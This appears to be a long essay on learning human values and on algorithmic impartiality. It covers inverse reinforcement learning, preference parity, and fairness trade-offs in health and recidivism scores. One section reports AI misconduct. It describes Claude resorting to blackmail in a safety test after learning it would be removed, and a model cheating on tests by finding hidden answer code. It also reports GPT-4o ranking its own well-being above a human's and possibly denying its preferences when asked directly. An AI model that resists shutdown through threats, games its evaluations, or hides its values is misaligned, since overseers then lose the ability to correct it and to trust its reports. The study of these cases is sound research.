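| Situation | Machine that aims at moral truth | Machine that aims at what people value on reflection |
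|---|---|---|
| Readers and players still disagree after full reflection | Keeps looking for the better answer | Looks for terms that both can live with |
| Everybody comes to approve of something cruel | Refuses if it has good evidence that it is wrong | Refuses only if its standard was fixed before people changed |
| Evolution turns out to explain a widely held value | Treats this as possible evidence against the value | Drops the value only if people would |
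| The machine could change what people value | May do so if the change brings them closer to the truth | Treats it as tampering unless they would endorse it |

On most ordinary decisions, the two machines would act alike. Both would correct factual mistakes, ignore residents' names and family connections, and refuse to exclude the newcomer's family as long as people's considered judgements condemned doing so. Both would have to consult those judgements, which the realist treats as the best evidence of what is valuable and the subjectivist treats as the standard for it. Either machine could misread the judgements, so both should accept correction from people.

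A designer who can't decide between moral realism and subjectivism could tell the machine to look for moral truth and to fall back on people's informed wishes if it finds none. But the machine would have to decide when it had found the truth, and a confident mistake would remove the fallback when people needed it. It would be safer to let the machine argue for its conclusion but not act on it until people have examined and accepted the argument. A subjectivist can agree to that without believing there is any moral truth to find, though a realist has to accept that people may reject a true conclusion, perhaps for generations, while those it would have protected go on being harmed.

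## Whether a person's goal can be learned without a value judgement

Realists and subjectivists both want a machine that can find out what people value, and the obvious way to do this is to observe what people do. If observation is enough, a resident's goals are data like the visitor figures, and fairness becomes a question only when the council decides how to weigh them. But if the machine also needs a judgement about what she *really* wants, somebody's values have already shaped the result before the council weighs anything.

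The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the reward function that best explains a person's behaviour. Most versions assume that people always choose the best available action, or depart from it only through random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead and putting off whatever takes effort. The program therefore has to work out both what a person wants and how those wants lead to actions.

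### One record of behaviour, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their model has three parts:

- The policy π is everything the person would do, in every situation.
- The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1.
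- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her reasoning, habits and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R explain a person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the machine knows π exactly.

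Imagine that a resident called Nadia buys a yearly pass to the sports ground and then spends her next fifty free evenings reading in the library. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | To do exactly what she did | More money for the library |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | The opposite of what she did | Closing the library |
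| Creature of habit | Does the same things whatever she wants | Nothing | Nothing either way |
| Procrastinator | Chooses well, except that she puts off effort | To exercise | A reminder, or a friend to go with |

The middle two predict every evening as well as the first and last, which are the only ones most people would consider. A machine that acted on the second would do her a great deal of harm.

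Hedging doesn't make the machine safe, either. Suppose one building is worth 1 to Nadia and the other −1, but the machine can't determine which is which. Backing the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off than the best choice would. Splitting the money evenly gives her 0, so she is certain to be 1 worse off, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a machine does, its loss is at least half the maximum under some reward function it can't rule out.

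### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Nadia's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first three explanations in the table are barely longer than this minimum. The rational one consists of the description of what she does, the rule "reward 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else", and an instruction to pick the highest reward. The other two need similarly short additions to the description.

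Simplicity also gives us no way to choose between a sensible explanation and one with the planner and reward reversed. If the planner p and reward R fit a person's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour, and the signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

These results depend on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true explanation was the shortest program. The proofs therefore cover only languages that can express operations like "take the negative" briefly, which is a mild restriction. A more important gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann argued for their remaining claim, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, without proving it. They pointed out that such an explanation must include the strength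 of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference.

They added that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer. An account of what Nadia wants would therefore also reflect the culture and history of whoever wrote it.

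### Whether the missing assumption is a value judgement

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions a machine needs "normative", because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. They compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. One can object that Nadia's wants are facts about her, and that the assumptions needed to infer them are no more value judgements than those physicists use to infer hidden causes from observations.

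The strength of the objection depends on which explanations the machine has to choose between. To exclude the anti-rational Nadia, it needs to assume only that people tend to pick what they prefer. In the formula that developers use to fit rewards to people's choices, the probability that she picks x over y depends only on β(u(x) − u(y)), where u is how much she values each option and β is how reliably she acts on those values. Reversing the sign of β and of both values leaves the probability unchanged. Assuming that β is positive excludes the anti-rational Nadia, and it is hard to see how any resident could reasonably object to that assumption.

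To decide between the rational reader and the procrastinator, the machine needs a standard for how well Nadia is managing her life. A programmer who admires exercise may find it more obvious that her evenings in the library are a mistake than one who admires books. The formula can't settle the matter neutrally, because it assumes that her errors are random and independent, while a procrastinator makes the same error every evening. Under the formula's assumption, if Nadia preferred sport and chose it 60 per cent of the time, the probability of fifty evenings in a row at the library would be 0.4⁵⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. The machine would therefore become practically certain that she prefers reading, even if she were procrastinating.

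The machine could ask the person what she wants, but if she says that she ought to exercise more, it has to decide whether she is expressing a wish or being polite. The order of questions in a survey can also change how people assess their own values. Looking inside her head would not remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one pair of cards that would beat her. Her brain would run a calculation about cards in the first case and about Bob in the second. An observer could tell the two cases apart only by knowing which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

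Despite this, Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They hope that a few weak assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made some progress in that direction by removing the requirement of a perfectly rational human from one important model. Weak assumptions rule out most of the absurd explanations, which may be enough for many purposes, but they leave a choice wherever the remaining explanations would lead to different actions.

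The same choice arises when the machine can influence the behaviour it is learning from. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may infer from their purchases that they love the product. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's goal when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that goal badly. But this definition has no neutral baseline, so a machine that could make an irrational person perfectly rational but leaves her as she is also counts as overriding her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their model does not yet account for ideas such as self-determination, which Nadia might appeal to if the machine offered to cure her of putting things off.

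### Wanting coffee and wanting someone to have it

Goals that refer to their holder need some translation before a machine can pursue them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. Its designers want the robot to want her to have coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, and let it learn what that reward is.

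A personal goal can be restated without self-reference. A mother's wish that her own son get into the team becomes the wish that this particular boy get in, which a machine with no son can pursue. The goal still favours him. A machine serving several parents would also need a way to combine their goals.

The resulting model is an assistance game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which describes what she wants, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Her actions can therefore serve to teach the robot as well as to complete the task. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible may be a poor teacher, because the robot never finds out where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

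In a small numerical example of the effect, a human wants paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she values paperclips slightly more, and the robot starts with no information about θ.

| What she makes | What the robot concludes | What it makes | Her total reward |
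|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips, her best choice if she were alone | θ is probably well above one half | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| One of each, as a signal | θ is close to one half | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's. By the same comparison, she does better by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot still needs an assumption about how she plans, because it could draw the wrong conclusion if it mistook a lesson for ordinary behaviour.

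The game also assumes that the human knows θ exactly and that θ never changes. The method of Malik and colleagues relaxes the assumption that she is rational, but still requires her to know her own reward fully. A resident who isn't sure what she wants from a library doesn't fit the model. The designers also judged, before the game began, that the machine should serve this person.

### Goals that live in a person's picture of the world

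Suppose Nadia is certain that she wants her neighbours to be happy. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* that it would still be hard for a machine to work out what her goal refers to.

He imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important, it has no reason to point it out, so he may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the system happens to show him news footage of mass graves, he will rank that world low, but the system may learn only that he prefers atrocities to stay out of the news.

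Asking him to rank the machine's actions instead of pictures would not fix this, because he can't predict all their effects. He may not have the concepts to understand some actions, just as genetic engineering would have made no sense to people a thousand years ago. His choices don't fully reveal his goal either. He cares about the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, and nothing he does could show how much.

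Wentworth explains these cases with the idea of a latent variable, which a model infers and nobody observes directly. People receive light and sound, and from these they infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Their values concern the real state of these inferred things, rather than their estimates of it. For example, someone who wants their neighbours to be happy doesn't want them merely to look happy.

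A capable machine will have a different and probably more accurate model of the world than Nadia's. Adopting her model would make its predictions worse, but the things she values may not appear in its own. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

The genocide and the ghosts raise different problems. Anyone who learned about the genocide would say at once that it mattered, so the machine lacked information about what to show people, and no one has to decide for them what they value. With the ghosts, someone does have to decide that. If a resident wants the library's dead founder to rest in peace, the machine could disregard the wish, honour the founder's memory, or persuade her that his ghost is content. Most people would reject the last option as deception, but choosing between the other two means deciding what she would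 care about if she stopped believing in ghosts, and she might disagree with the answer.

### People without a complete ranking

All these models assume there is a ranking to learn. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people's ultimate ends are many and sometimes conflict. Someone who values both liberty and equality may have to give up some of one for the other, and Berlin denied that any single formula could always determine how much.

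That doesn't yet show that a ranking is missing, because people can rank things that have no common unit. Nobody can measure television and falling in love on one scale, but few people would struggle to choose between them, as Goodman (2021) observes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) made the stronger claim that two comparable things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides the three that most people assume are the only ones (better, worse and equally good).

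She asks readers to imagine tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. The coffee is sharp and the tea is soothing, and neither tastes better to the drinker. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first, but it may still not taste better than the coffee. If the coffee and the first tea had been equal, any improvement to the tea would have put it ahead. So they weren't equal, even though neither was better. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since the drinker has tasted both and is the authority on what tastes better to her.

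Another version of the argument doesn't rest on one person's reaction. Take two very different careers. The first is better than the second if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. It seems plausible that a single dollar never turns the worse career into the better one. If so, there must be some salary at which neither is better. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

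Two options are on a par for a person when neither is better and they are not equally good. No utility function can describe such a person, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Goodman explains what this means for a machine that learns from choices. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the machine infers that she likes pie at least as much. If it also learns that she prefers pie with cream to plain pie, it predicts that she will reliably choose pie with cream over sorbet. Neither inference is safe if pie and sorbet are on a par, because she had to pick something and her choice revealed no preference.

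Chang still has to show that such options are comparable. She imagines a long line of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to someone with no talent, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before. Mozart is plainly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. If such a small step can't make comparable things incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this may repeat the ancient fallacy of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If he is right, "comparable" may just be vague. That would weaken the case for a fourth relation, but it would not give the machine a complete ranking to learn.

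A machine can at least represent the gap with a range of weights. For example, it could describe a resident as putting between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight on the library and the rest on the sports ground, and rank one plan above another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range.

| Plan (library, sports ground) | Value with weight 0.4 on the library | Value with weight 0.6 on the library |
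|---|---|---|
| A: (60, 40) | 48 | 52 |
| A with a small improvement: (61, 40) | 48.4 | 52.6 |
| B: (40, 60) | 52 | 48 |

The improved plan beats A at every weight, but neither beats B at every weight, as with the tea and the coffee. Chang would object that leaving pairs unranked misses the difference between things that are on a par and things that nobody can compare. The designers also have to choose the range of weights. When the machine has to act, something other than the resident's ranking will decide between A and B.

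Chang thinks the person should settle a hard choice. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes machines that recognise hard choices and bring people into them, and she argues that it is never right to toss a coin just because the options are on a par. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she thinks people can make an option more valuable by committing themselves to it. If Harry and Tom are on a par, for example, someone can make Harry the best person to spend her life with by committing to him. If Chang is right, a machine could not have learned from any earlier evidence that she should choose Harry, because it wasn't true until she committed to him.

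This may be hard to put into practice. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify when options are incommensurable, and that in many settings calling in a human doesn't fully solve the problem. A budgeting machine may make thousands of small allocations a day, and the council would save no work if it had to decide each one.

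### Several acceptable accounts of one person

In *Goodhart*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could reasonably draw different conclusions about what that person wants. The conclusion depends on how one models the person, and several models may be acceptable. In his view no set of "True Values" exists, so a machine shouldn't treat the models as competing guesses at it.

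Since a machine has to model people in some way, it should learn how they want it to model them. It should also avoid pushing the world into strange states where the acceptable models conflict. The models of Nadia as a keen reader and as a procrastinator both support keeping the two buildings open, and they conflict only over more drastic plans. On this view, a machine that keeps to plans both models support isn't missing anything better, because the idea of her preferences stops making sense in the strange states.

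Even if there is no fact about what someone wants, there can be a fact about whether a machine serves her well. Steiner thinks a machine should aim somewhere within a "fuzzy blob" of reasonable interpretations, and a machine that closes both buildings is clearly outside it. A reader raises a harder problem, which is that new technology makes the future unlike the past, so sometimes every available option is strange.

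The proposal is also circular, as Steiner acknowledges, because the machine needs some way to model people before it can learn how they want to be modelled. Nadia may say that the machine should go by her words and not her habits. A machine that starts by relying on what people say will accept this, but one that starts by relying on behaviour may disregard it because she rarely acts on what she says. Either result would confirm the machine's starting point. Steiner is content for people to want a particular kind of reasoning from a machine "with no deep justification needed", but on a disputed goal the choice of starting point can favour one side.

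### Shared concepts and language models

Wentworth himself gives a reason for optimism. The concept of a tree describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you a lot about others. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could find the concept useful. If intelligent systems tend to converge on such concepts, a machine may already have what it needs to understand many human goals. The argument works for trees and probably for pain, but not for ghosts. It is doubtful for "the heart of the old town", a pattern that may exist only for people who share a certain history.

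Language models strengthen the case. Their training text is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising one another, so the models learn the common assumptions about motives that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer must have. In Li and Shi's loyalty tests, for example, most models usually kept their principals' secrets while still doing the work, which they could hardly have done without some understanding of secrets and bargaining.

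This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns behaviour without any assumptions about what it means. What people write is also behaviour, and a model that takes it as sincere evidence of what they want is making the kind of assumption the theorem shows is necessary. But the practical worry is weaker, because nobody has to write the assumptions down and most of them are so widely shared that no resident would dispute them. Where the writers disagree about what counts as laziness or self-respect, the model will reflect the views that were common in its training text or favoured by the people who trained it further.

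### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

A machine may know what someone wants and do something else. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, mentions that Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail after learning that it would be removed. This happened in a 2025 safety test set in a fictional company, where the model had read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair. The model understood that the engineer wanted to keep the affair secret and used this to threaten him.

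METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol this year support the same conclusion. A model that can find hidden code containing the expected answer could very probably also tell that the testers wanted it to solve the task. Its behaviour doesn't prove that it knew this, but ignorance of what cheating is would be an unlikely explanation.

Language models seem to have concepts close to many of the things people value, but this answers only part of Wentworth's problem. Designers still have to make the model's goal refer to those things, and training usually relies on ratings, which record how an answer looks to the rater. A model that understands happiness well can still learn from such ratings to produce whatever makes people report that they are happy.

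### What would settle the dispute

The theorem rules out learning a goal from behaviour alone, so the open question is whether everybody affected could accept the extra assumptions. Researchers could test this by asking several teams with different politics and from different cultures to write down when they would count a choice as a mistake. A machine would then apply each team's rules to the same records and draw up a budget for each. If the budgets were nearly the same, the value judgements would make little difference in practice, but if they differed, the council would know which judgement it had to defend.

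Another test would give people an account of what they want and ask whether they accept it. Because people are open to persuasion, the researchers should argue equally well for an opposing account to a similar group. If both groups agreed with what they heard, that would be some evidence for Steiner's view that there is no single goal to find. Researchers could test Chang's claim by offering people two plans they find hard to compare, then slightly improving one. If nearly everyone switched to the improved plan, the two had probably been equally good. If most people still hesitated, a single score would be the wrong thing for the machine to learn.

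Finding out whether machines pursue the goals they understand requires a separate test, in which the highest-scoring action differs from what the user clearly wants and the machine has no sign that anyone is watching.

The answers may well vary with the goal. Teams that disagreed about much else would probably agree that Nadia wants to avoid pain and have somewhere to spend her evenings, but they would be less likely to agree on whether the machine should remind her about the pass.

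## Whether applying one rule to everyone makes a system impartial

The machine can apply the council's assumptions to every resident in the same way. That prevents personal favours, but the rule itself may still favour some people over others. This can happen because of the quantity the machine predicts, the meaning of "fair" its designers chose, its owner's opinions, or unwritten values it absorbed in training. Researchers have described a real case of each, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

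### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to score patients and pick out those who need help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used example of this software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates at the time, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

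The software did not use race as an input. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more care. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than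 White patients with the same score.

This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and that Black patients trust doctors less and may get worse treatment from them. The program therefore learned to give lower scores to people who had received less care.

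To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three new predictors on the same data, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top group |
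|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could defend any of these targets, and each predictor applies the same formula to every patient. Yet changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. As with the swapped weights in the town's budget, the change moved resources from one group to another, though neither group appeared in the formula.

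The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost, because the programmes exist partly to save money. The dispute is therefore partly about the goal, between an insurer and sick patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, so even someone who cared only about money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead.

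When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Among patients with equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were still working on a version for general use.

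*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a study of health care datasets, tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between predicting costs and predicting chronic conditions. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to identify the less biased target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined the choice of inputs as well as the target in the same case. Some facts about a patient, such as living near a specialist, may help to predict spending without showing much about illness, so adding them can make a program better at predicting the wrong target.

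### Two meanings of "fair" that can conflict

People who agree on the target may still disagree about what it means to predict it fairly. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that the disparity ProPublica found followed from the equal reliability Northpointe cited.

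Suppose the town's library asks borrowers for a deposit of 30 if its machine predicts that they will return books late. Of its 600 student borrowers, 50 per cent will be late, as will 30 per cent of its 600 pensioners. In each group, the machine fails to flag 30 per cent of those who will be late, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will be late.

| | Students | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|
| Will be late | 300 | 180 |
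| Will be on time | 300 | 420 |
| Late, and flagged | 210 | 126 |
| On time, but flagged | 140 | 84 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 210 of 350, or 60% | 126 of 210, or 60% |
| Share of punctual people flagged | 140 of 300, or about 47% | 84 of 420, or 20% |

The last row is the false positive rate. A punctual student is more than twice as likely as a punctual pensioner to have to pay, and pays 14 on average, compared with 6. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any numbers:

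FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate (the share of the group who will be late), PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of late returners the machine misses. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the machine's flags are never wrong. In the data on COMPAS, from Broward County in Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended within two years and 39 per cent of white defendants did.

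The library could aim for equal error rates instead. Suppose it flagged only 20 per cent of punctual students and missed 30 per cent of late ones, the same rates as for pensioners. A flag would then be correct for 78 per cent of the students who received one, but only 60 per cent of the pensioners. Pensioners could complain that they were paying deposits on weaker evidence than students.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

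- **Calibration:** among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.6, 60 per cent really will be late.
- **Balance for late returners:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for punctual people:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the machine predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of late returners in a group, and y the average score of punctual people. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x and y are the same for students and pensioners, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly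 equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the machine with a librarian would not avoid the conflict. Adding criteria doesn't avoid it either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of three common criteria (equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration) are incompatible when base rates differ. It extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria. It also shows that removing all trace of group membership from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, makes them useless for prediction.

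Calibration treats people with the same score alike, while the balance conditions treat people who behave the same way alike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and found that no single cut-off closed the gap in error rates. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could close it. The library could therefore equalise its errors by demanding a deposit from pensioners at a lower risk score than from students, but it would no longer be applying one rule to everyone.

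### Whether context can decide which measure matters

A conflict between definitions wouldn't matter much if the situation always made clear which one to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three examples where it might. If a positive screening test only leads to a second look, it may matter most to miss an equally small share of cases in each group. When a court decides whether to detain someone, a false positive puts a person in custody who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter most. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different patients.

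This reply works well where one kind of error is plainly worse than the others. It also explains why the health program and the library raise different complaints. A high score in the health program brought patients extra care, so the patients it missed had the most to complain about. The library charges the borrowers it flags, so punctual borrowers who are flagged have the strongest complaint. If the library sent flagged borrowers reminders instead, a mistaken flag would hardly matter. Changing how a prediction is used can therefore reduce the conflict, even though the theorem still holds.

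But the same decision can often harm people in different ways. Punctual students want a low false positive rate. The library wants to know that the people it asks for deposits are likely to be late, and anyone waiting for a book wants the library to miss few late borrowers. The context shows what each of them stands to lose, but not whose loss should count most.

Philosophers disagree about this too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) reports that calibration still has the strongest claim to be a real requirement of fairness. One argument is that calibration depends only on how the model behaves, whereas error rates also depend on how risk is spread through a population. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if the same score means different things for students and pensioners, whoever uses it has a reason to treat the two groups differently.

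*Does calibration mean what they say it means* objects that people belong to many groups at once. A borrower may be a student, a nurse and a resident of a new estate, and a score of 0.6 may be accurate for students as a whole but too high for nurses. Someone has to choose the groups before anyone can check whether the scores are calibrated, which repeats Gert's point that a claim of impartiality must name a group. Comparing error rates also requires choosing groups, so the objection weakens calibration's special status without making equal error rates the better test. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) does prefer equal error rates, and accepts some loss of calibration to get them. In a model corrected with its method, FairDream, one measure of the gap in calibration between women and men rose from 0.09 to 0.2.

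All these measures also assume that the records of who was late or who reoffended are fair. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a recidivism tool predicts future arrests, which partly reflect where the police patrol. Similarly, if librarians forgive pensioners who return a book two days late, part of the difference between 50 and 30 per cent comes from that leniency. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that improving a fairness measure does not bring justice if the "correct" answers came from discriminatory judgements. A system could therefore meet any of the conditions above and still pass on the partiality of whoever kept the records.

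### The owner's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's posts when users asked about abortion or US immigration.

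Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, which contains xAI's standing instructions to the model. The prompt told it to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the model, when asked for its opinion, used Musk's as a guide because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

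On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to match the company's position. The company added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, xAI also said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

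The evidence is a few public examples, and the behaviour was inconsistent. One user who asked the same question saw the model search for Grok's earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". Still, xAI's confirmation makes it reasonably certain that the searches were not a coincidence.

If the model had consulted Musk every time, it would have treated all its users alike, and an auditor who swapped two users' names would have got the same answer. The answer might still have changed if Musk had changed his mind. To detect this kind of partiality, an auditor has to vary the opinions of the people who control the system, as well as the identity of the people it serves. The town could test its machine by giving it invented posts in which the mayor supports the library, then posts in which she supports the sports ground, and comparing the two budgets.

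Grok's searches were easy to spot because the model displayed them. An owner's views could also reach a model through the examples its trainers chose or the answers they rewarded, and then it would have nothing to look up. An instruction to think independently can't remove an opinion that training has already built in, and the owner writes that instruction too. (Tests of political balance try to detect such opinions from a model's answers.)

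### Values nobody wrote down

A model may also favour some people without anyone having intended it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what language models value by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and asked each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

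Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The more capable the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome. They fitted a curve for each country,

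U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. It put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright.

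If a model used these exchange rates to allocate medical aid, it could apply them to everyone and still be grossly partial. No engineer would have written the rates down, and they would be hard to find by reading the model's answers one at a time. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, a second opinion from another company's model would offer less protection than it seems to.

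But the figure of 10 to 1 is less reliable than it looks, because the exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between the curves, which exaggerates small differences. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b gives a rate of about 10 to 1, while a gap of 1.4 gives about 4 to 1. The method also forces the model to choose, so it could not refuse to rank the lives, even though refusing would seem fairer to most people.

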